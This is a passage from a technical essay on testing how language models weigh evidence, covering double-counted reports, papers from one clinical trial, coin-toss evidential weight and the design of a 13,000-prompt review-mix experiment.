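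| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreement at every level of δ. At δ = 1, where the three reports could not disagree, it counted them as nearly three separate reports, although the prompt stated the correlation. Two open models did worse at that level, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma-3-27B. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed within about 0.002 of the correct weight at δ = 0.3 and 0.6.

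GPT-6 Luna gave three agreeing reports a weight of only 0.67 at δ = 0.3 and 0.78 at δ = 0.6. Luna stayed too near the stated prior both when the reports overlapped and when they were independent, so a tester who used only overlapping reports might mistakenly conclude that Luna was discounting them because they shared a source.

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by asking the models to use only the earliest report from each source. They scored each answer by its squared difference from the exact probability. The figures below are the square roots of the average scores, which give a typical error.

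At δ = 1, the instruction cut Haiku's typical error from 0.18 to 0.03. At δ = 0, where the reports from a source were independent and each deserved full weight, it raised Haiku's error from 0.12 to 0.21. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so at δ = 0 they discarded four of the six useful reports, and their error rose from almost nothing to 0.21. A vaguer note said that copies add nothing and that other reports from the same source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of these four models, but it helped Haiku much less at δ = 1.

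A model that obeys a count-once instruction isn't necessarily weighing the evidence better. The instruction is correct for the copied kettle reviews, but it would be harmful if three buyers had each tested their own kettle and posted the results on the same website.

### Knowing where a report came from

The prompts in that experiment stated the correlation outright. Most documents give only clues to a shared origin, such as a byline or the name of a trial, so a model has to detect the connection and then take it into account. Two studies from October 2026 measured these steps separately.

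For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which messages disagreed about a simple fact, such as whether a binder was in the upper or lower cabinet. Some messengers passed on the same original record and others passed on separate ones. The researchers asked a model which record each message came from and, in a fresh prompt, which answer the evidence supported.

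The study tested 13 models and changed the messages in three steps. The first step repeated a report, the second had another messenger pass on the same record, and the third gave that messenger a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the choices of five models across the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Ideally, the choices would move only at the third step, when a separate record appears.

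| Model | Correct about the records | Report repeated | Another messenger, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal. Repeating the report and adding a messenger with nothing new moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by a total of 27.0 points, as much as the separate record did. Yet the model had correctly identified where the messages came from in 97.4% of cases. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved in the opposite direction when a report was only repeated. It may have treated the repetition as suspicious, but the choices alone aren't enough to confirm that.

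The effect of a separate record also depended on what else was in the prompt. In another part of the study, Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with each source's track record and the quality of its current evidence. Independence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7, because Sol followed the track records almost completely. None of the three factors moved Qwen3.8-27B's choices by more than one point, although the model could identify them when asked.

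These scenarios have no single correct answer, so a small effect isn't necessarily an error. A model that must pick one of two answers may also become less confident without changing its choice. But it is hard to justify a model being almost unaffected by independence, quality and track record across 300 scenarios.

For three Qwen models, the researchers then added a rule to prompts that already listed the relevant facts by source. Part of the rule was that reports from the same underlying evidence are not independent support. The rule raised the effect of a separate record by 19 to 22 points compared with the list alone.

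In another control, the researchers added irrelevant text of similar length instead. For Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the effect from 28.6 to 42.6 points, close to the 44.8 reached with the list and the rule. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the irrelevant text lowered the effect from 35.0 to 30.0 points, while the list with the rule raised it to 58.2. The rule therefore probably helped the smaller model, but much of the larger model's gain over the original prompt could have come from any extra text.

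### Two papers from one clinical trial

The same problem is common in medical evidence. A single trial can lead to several papers, with a main report followed by analyses of subgroups, side effects or later follow-up. Systematic reviewers link these papers and count the trial once. If a model reads five papers from one successful trial and one paper from each of two unsuccessful trials, five of the seven papers are positive even though two of the three trials were unsuccessful.

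*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this correction. One of its cases concerns the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model first sees the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

In the recognition task, GPT-5.5 saw both candidate papers and had to say which one was independent of the first paper. It answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three drug claims, with the candidates shown in both orders. In a separate prompt, the only candidate it saw was the later paper from the same trial as the first paper. It had to assess the combined evidence, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration, and it said the paper was independent in all five attempts for each claim.

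The small open model Qwen3-4B made the same error on the two claims for which it gave valid answers. GPT-5.5 correctly treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged in 45 control attempts, which included exact repeats of a passage. A model could therefore pass a test that uses only word-for-word copies and still miscount papers from the same trial.

These results look more precise than they are because they repeat a few cases. GPT-5.5's 15 wrong answers cover only three drug claims, because the researchers asked about each one five times with identical input. The recognition task was also easier in one respect, because it showed two papers side by side and asked directly about their origin. A closer comparison would show the later STRIVE paper alone and ask whether it came from the same trial as the first.

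The wrong label also doesn't show how much weight GPT-5.5 gave the paper, since the model could have called it independent corroboration and still barely changed its assessment of the drug. A second paper from the same trial can add useful detail and fairly raise a reader's confidence, so a tester measuring double counting would have to compare the model's probability after the second STRIVE paper with its probability after ARISE.

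Krishna and colleagues tested a remedy on two later claims. They showed the models the trial identifiers and told them to group papers by trial. For both claims, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none. It also continued to credit the separate trials, so the instruction avoided the main drawback of the count-once rule, which is that models discard independent evidence. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error every time, even with the instruction. But the researchers had already identified the trials, and a prompt with ordinary papers might not contain the identifiers.

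Paraphrases can mislead models as well. Krishna and colleagues cite Naphade's finding that rewordings of the same content can persuade a model more than separate supporting documents. In a mix test that uses web pages, several pages on the majority side may restate one press release. A model that follows those pages will appear to underweight the minority side, even if it gives every page equal weight.

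### Changing one quantity at a time

A tester can separate the three quantities with four sets of kettle reviews. The last column gives the correct probability that the kettle is good if each buyer is right 70% of the time and the starting odds are even.

| Reviews in the prompt | Number of reviews | Share positive | Number of buyers | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:2, each from a different buyer | 6 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.84 |
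| 8:4, each from a different buyer | 12 | 0.67 | 12 | 0.97 |
| 8:4, the six reviews from the 4:2 set shown twice | 12 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 6:6, each from a different buyer | 12 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.50 |

Showing the six reviews twice adds no new buyers, so the answer should stay at 0.84. Replacing the six copies with reviews from six new buyers should raise it to 0.97. A model that counts reviews without checking who wrote them would give 0.97 both times. An 8:4 mix and a 6:6 mix, each from twelve buyers, differ only in the share of positive reviews.

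The copies should come in more than one form, because GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats well but papers from the same trial badly. One version could repeat each review word for word, and another could reword it under the same buyer's name. A follow-up review by the same buyer after another month of use is harder to score. It adds some evidence, but the tester can calculate how much only if the prompt states how closely the buyer's two opinions are related.

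Testers should use a separate prompt to ask how many different buyers wrote the reviews. If the model outputs twelve when there are six, it failed to detect the copies. An answer of six means it detected them, but if it still gives 0.97, it counted them as additional evidence.

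## What a shifted answer proves about weighing

Controlling for order, copies and prior views makes a mix test cleaner, but the tester still has to get from the model's answers to a claim about weighing. Suppose a model forecasts that 30% of future buyers will like a kettle when the mix is 3:7, and 70% when it is 7:3. The conclusion that the model weighed the reviews depends on three premises:

1. Only the mix changed between the prompts.
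2. The answer moved as the target rule predicts.
3. Nothing except weighing the reviews would have moved it that way.

Weighing here means that each review affects the answer through the information it gives about the kettle, and that more informative reviews have a larger effect.

Testers can largely establish the first premise by building the prompts carefully, for example by changing one review at a time from praise to a complaint of similar length. Establishing the second requires testing enough mixes to distinguish the target rule from similar ones, since even the answers of a model that only follows the majority can have a correlation of 0.87 with the mix. The third is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about every other possible explanation.

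*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) calls for studies of AI agents to rule out explanations that come from the input, the training or the measurement, but not competing accounts of the same process. By that standard, a test that varies the mix of reviews has to rule out the possibility that the model is merely responding to cheerful words. It doesn't have to settle whether the model averages the reviews or applies Bayes' rule, since both are ways of weighing them.

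A sound test of weighing doesn't show that the model's answer is true. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a model's sensitivity to cues about evidence as a measure of factual correctness. For example, a model could weigh ten kettle reviews perfectly and still recommend a bad kettle because the reviews were fake.

### Tone, counting and recall

A model that responded only to how pleasant the prompt sounds would give answers that rise with the share of positive reviews, much as the mean does, because praise usually sounds more pleasant than complaints.

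In an example from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-70B, an older open model, judged whether a text about four horses pulling a carriage supported, contradicted or left open the statement that the horses were scrawny. Inserting the emotive word "joyous" before "horses" shifted 0.7 of the total probability between the three answers. The model's explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, although joyous horses can still be scrawny.

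A tester can separate tone from content by writing complaints cheerfully and praise grumpily. For example, "The shop was lovely about refunding my leaking kettle" is a cheerful complaint, and "I hate to admit it, but nothing has gone wrong in a miserable year of daily use" is grumpy praise. With nine grumpy favourable reviews and three cheerful complaints, the uniform-prior rule gives 0.71. A model that follows tone would answer as if there were three favourable reviews and nine complaints, for which the rule gives 0.29. Tone is relevant evidence for some questions, though, such as how much people enjoyed a film.

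A second kind of model only counts the positive and negative reviews. Counting is enough to tell how many buyers liked the kettle, but not whether it leaks. To detect counting, the tester can use six positive and six negative reviews, attribute the complaints to people who tested the kettle over a long period and the praise to people who used it once, then swap the attributions. A model that only counts will give the same answer both times. It is safer to leave out star ratings, because the model can count them without reading the text of the reviews.

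A model's measured response can also depend on how the input divides up the evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) kept the content of the evidence fixed and changed only which records were grouped together as one contribution. Across six public models, wrongly splitting a group raised the measured effect of the evidence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging groups lowered it by 9 to 32. These shifts don't show how models treat ordinary lists of reviews, because the method combines each group and limits its contribution before the model answers.

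A third kind of model recalls the real verdict, as GPT-4 may have done with films. Recall can make the answers match the mix of positive and negative inputs across different films, but it can't make them change when the tester varies the mix for a single film. Varying the mix within each subject therefore reveals when a model is relying on recall.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can also perform well by memorizing experimental materials that leaked into their training data. The risk is greater for famous experiments, because the training text may contain the standard materials and descriptions of how people respond. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes asking other language models trained on the same literature to forecast how a person would respond. If they can predict the result, the tested model's result may reflect familiarity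 with the literature.

Suppose a model's answers follow the reports when the tone points the other way, and follow the reliable reviewers when they are outnumbered, even for invented kettles. Someone could always suggest a more elaborate shortcut that produces all of these results, but it would be hard to distinguish from weighing as defined above.

### An unchanged label

When the mix of reviews changes, a model can use the changed reviews and still give the same label if it started far from the point where the label switches. Testers overlook this when they make the opposite inference, that an unchanged label means the model ignored those reviews.

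Siegel and colleagues criticize an earlier test of models' explanations on these grounds. The test inserted a word into a text and counted the word as relevant only if the model's top answer changed. Like the flip rate, it could therefore miss a rise in a label's probability from 1% to 49%. On the log-odds scale, that rise equals the combined weight of more than five reviews that are each 70% reliable. Siegel and colleagues instead measured the total change in the probabilities of all the labels.

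Labels are more useful when there are many trials. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested 75 models with a version of that score that doesn't need probabilities, and found that this version accounted for most of the variation in the original score. In a mix test, some kettles will start near the switching point, so the flip rate over hundreds of them can reveal an effect that can't be seen in any single one. We can still learn very little from an unchanged label on one kettle.

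Probabilities can also hide the effect of new evidence. If a model answers in whole percentages, a fall from 97.4% to 96.6% disappears because both round to 97%. New praise and new complaints can cancel out, leaving the probability unchanged even though the model used every review. The model may then have much more evidence for the same answer, but the answer alone can't show whether the model treats that answer as better supported.

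### One head in two tosses, twenty in forty

Li and colleagues built their coin-toss study, *Same Answer, Different Future*, around this problem. They distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its evidential *weight*, which is how many new observations it is worth.

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a prediction of 0.50 under the uniform-prior rule. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, in the first case but only to 22/43, or 0.51, in the second. If the next ten tosses are all heads, the predictions rise to 0.86 and 0.60. The second prediction changes less because it is based on forty earlier tosses instead of two.

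To measure weight, the researchers gave a model some old tosses, added new ones and recorded its answer. They repeated this with different shares of heads in each set and fitted the line

p = c + aπ + Sκ.

Here p is the model's answer after the new tosses, expressed as a probability of heads. The share of heads is π in the old tosses and κ in the new ones, and c is a constant. The slope a is how strongly the answer still depends on the old tosses, and S is how strongly it depends on the new ones. If there are m new tosses, the weight is

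w = m·a/S.

A Bayesian reasoner with a uniform prior shows why this works. After n old tosses and m new ones, its answer is

(nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2).

So a is n/(n + m + 2) and S is m/(n + m + 2). Dividing a by S and multiplying by m gives n, the number of old tosses. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64.

Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the study, failed by giving the older tosses too little weight. It read the counts from 64 tosses and then from 16 new ones, and its estimate had a slope of 0.23 on the old share and 0.42 on the new share. It therefore treated the 64 old tosses as if they were about 9 (16 × 0.23/0.42).

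Because w is a ratio, uniformly cautious answers don't change it. If a model halves its response to old and new tosses alike, a and S both fall by half and w stays the same. This is useful for comparing readouts, but it also means a correct weight doesn't guarantee a correct response curve.

### What 64 tosses were worth

The study covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model saw 64 coin tosses either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts, such as 27 heads and 37 tails. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so a model should give either one the weight of 64 tosses. Each model then saw 16 more tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and had to give either the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred.

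Across the models and both questions, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when listed and 9 to 151 when summarized. The table gives the weights for five models.

| Model | Listed, next toss | Counts, next toss | Listed, next hundred | Counts, next hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
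| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

Larger models were no closer to 64. The six models with up to 32 billion parameters were off by an average factor of 2.1, and the three largest by 2.5. The one improvement with size was that the three largest models gave lists and summaries nearly the same weight when the question was about the next toss, although both weights were too low.

The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the regression. They paired lists of 64 tosses with summaries of 64 tosses that had led the same model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both. Comparing only the first estimates would not have revealed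 these differences.

A weight can also be an average of very different responses. After Qwen3-235B read a summary and then new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses repeated the old proportion. The rest used the new tosses in various ways. Its weight of 100 therefore doesn't mean that it consistently revises a little too slowly.

The layout of the new evidence also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's next-outcome probability followed 16 new tosses with a slope of 0.36 when they were on a separate line with their own heading, but with a slope of zero when they continued the old list. The correct slope was about 0.20 in both cases.

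Reasoning removed most of these problems. When three of the models worked through the question before answering, they usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. Sixty-four tosses were then weighted as 58 to 67 in either form. The answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong. In traces where a miscount made a difference, Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its own count 179 times out of 183. Counting also used many output tokens, with a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 for a list of 64 tosses.

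Some commercial models came close to the right weight. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them the weight of 66 whether they were listed or summarized, although its reasoning can't be switched off. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol gave them the weight of 67 to 72 when they were listed but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. The very wide range among the open models therefore doesn't apply to every current model.

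Li and colleagues think that models answering directly keep no running count of their evidence and have to recover its weight from the text each time they answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later stages of processing cut the content slope to 34% of its original value and the weight to 29%. This result fits their explanation, but they note that it doesn't rule out a separate store of weight.

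Another experiment changed the models' internal activity so that they gave the answer a different list of tosses would have produced. In two small models, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of this artificial change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In these models, the artificial belief had the right content but little weight. The result isn't general, however, because in Qwen3.8-27B such changes persisted at least as well as the effect of real tosses.

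### Strength and weight in people

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992, reprinted 2002) draws a similar distinction for human judgement. The *strength* of evidence is how extreme it is, such as the share of heads in a sample of coin flips or the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Its *weight* is how much it deserves to be trusted, which depends on, for example, the size of the sample or the credibility of the letter's writer. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) reports that people focus too much on strength, so they are overconfident when the evidence is extreme but scarce and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful.

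Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and we want to know whether that side is heads. Four heads in five tosses give a probability of 0.77 that it is, while 22 heads in 40 give 0.84. The larger sample is stronger evidence because heads lead by four instead of three, even though 80% heads looks much more impressive than 55%.

People tend to give sample size too little influence, whereas some of the models in the coin study gave a summary of 64 tosses twice the influence it deserved. In both cases, a person's or model's current estimate can be a poor guide to how much evidence it rests on.

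### How far coins carry over to reviews

Coin tosses are unusually simple evidence because they are independent, each counts equally, and the number of heads and tails contains everything relevant. Sixty-four reviews may include copies, some reviews by careless buyers and one by an expert, so there is no reason to expect them to count as 64 equal, independent pieces of evidence. Tversky (1990), in an earlier report also titled *Decision Under Conflict*, notes that real-life evidence often can't be divided neatly into strength and weight.

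The basic warning still applies to reviews. Two models can both forecast that 70% of buyers will like a kettle, but after three new complaints one may abandon that forecast while the other hardly changes it. The effect of format probably applies too, since websites show the same opinions both as individual reviews and as totals. The weights in the table are much less likely to apply.

Reasoning may also help less with reviews. Writing down the counts worked because the counts were all the models needed. When a source stated the coin's rate of heads without the number of tosses behind it, the three reasoning models had no count to use. Their methods ranged from ignoring the source to calculating the chance that it was right, and the stated rate carried only as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses. Similarly, when a review calls a kettle "reliable", the reader has to decide how much weight to give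 that opinion.

Beyond coin tosses, Igoe and colleagues found that models overreacted to real scientific evidence in biology. They measured this with a slope that is 1 when updates are the right size and lower when they are too large. The slope ranged from 0.13 for an untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning to 0.89 for a version trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

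Their results also confirm that a model can forecast accurately and still update by the wrong amount. The model with the most accurate forecasts overall had a slope of 0.41, so its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. The models also made errors about relevance that can't arise with coins. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way as the drug in question, and most gave too much weight to broad summaries of activity across the genome.

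Each piece of evidence in that benchmark was a short structured summary of a measurement, so the evidence was still tidier than a page of reviews. How models weigh free text probably also depends on things neither study varied, such as style and detail.

### A test with 13,000 prompts

A tester can answer most of these objections with a single design. It uses fifty invented products, each with twelve reviews by different buyers. Every review has a favourable and a critical version, which discuss the same feature at similar length and have no star rating. The model forecasts how many of the next hundred buyers will be satisfied.

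The tester runs all thirteen mixes, from 0:12 to 12:0, and changes one review from critical to favourable at each step. With k favourable reviews, the uniform-prior target is (k + 1)/14, so it rises by about seven percentage points per step. Every mix appears in ten orders. Each prompt also has a counterpart with the polarities swapped, so that the features it praises become the ones that buyers criticize. The total is

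13 mixes × 10 orders × 2 polarity assignments × 50 products = 13,000 prompts.

At 0:12 and 12:0, all the reviews agree and both assignments contain the same texts, so the second assignment simply provides ten more orders.

Three additions cover what the basic grid can't. First, wherever one side has fewer reviews, the tester replaces that side's reviews with neutral ones. Second, the tester asks in separate prompts for the forecast out of a hundred and for a yes-or-no answer to whether most future buyers will be satisfied. Third, the tester adds four new reviews to each mix, either one favourable and three critical or the reverse, and calculates the weight of the original twelve. For an ideal reasoner, a is 12/18, S is 4/18 and w is 4 × 12/4, or 12.

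| Part of the design | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| All thirteen mixes | The model follows the majority and ignores the margin |
| Ten orders | The position of the reviews moved the answer |
| Swapped polarities | A few important features decided the verdict |
| Fifty invented products | The model recalled a real verdict |
| Neutral replacements | The number of reviews or the length of the prompt moved the answer |
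| Two readouts | The label hid a change in the forecast |
| Follow-up reviews | The forecast was right but had the wrong weight behind it |

Running everything in full would take 98,000 prompts. The basic grid needs 13,000, the neutral replacements 10,000 and the follow-up reviews 26,000, and the second readout doubles the sum of 49,000. Using the neutral replacements and follow-up reviews for only ten of the products reduces the total from 98,000 to 40,400.

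The test is less precise than the number of prompts suggests, because prompts about the same product aren't independent. If the effect of the complaints varies between products with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average over fifty products has a standard error of about 0.03. Adding products would reduce this error, but it would hardly change if each product's inputs were shown in more orders.

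Tone or simple counting could still explain a shifted answer, because the favourable reviews in this design will usually sound pleasant and all the buyers are equally reliable. To test for tone, the tester can rewrite the 9:3 and 3:9 prompts with the tones reversed, which takes 2,000 more prompts per readout. To test for counting, the tester has to ask about a matter of fact, such as whether the kettle leaks, instead of how many buyers will be satisfied, and state a different reliability for each side's buyers. At 6:6 this takes another 2,000 prompts, because each side has to be the more reliable one in turn.

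The two versions of a review may also differ in strength, which the tester can roughly check by showing each one to the model alone. The target forecast assumes a uniform prior, so a model whose prior is that most products please their buyers could reasonably give higher forecasts. The weight w should still be 12, because a stronger prior lowers a and S by the same factor.

The results for the follow-up reviews are harder to interpret because those reviews always come last. A model that favours the end of a prompt will seem to give the original twelve reviews too little weight. Putting the follow-up reviews first in half of the prompts, with dates to mark them as newer, would show how much of the result comes from position.

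Results for invented products may also not hold for real brands. A tester who wants to know how a model handles real shopping questions has to repeat part of the grid with real products, even though the model's memory of those products can then affect the answer.
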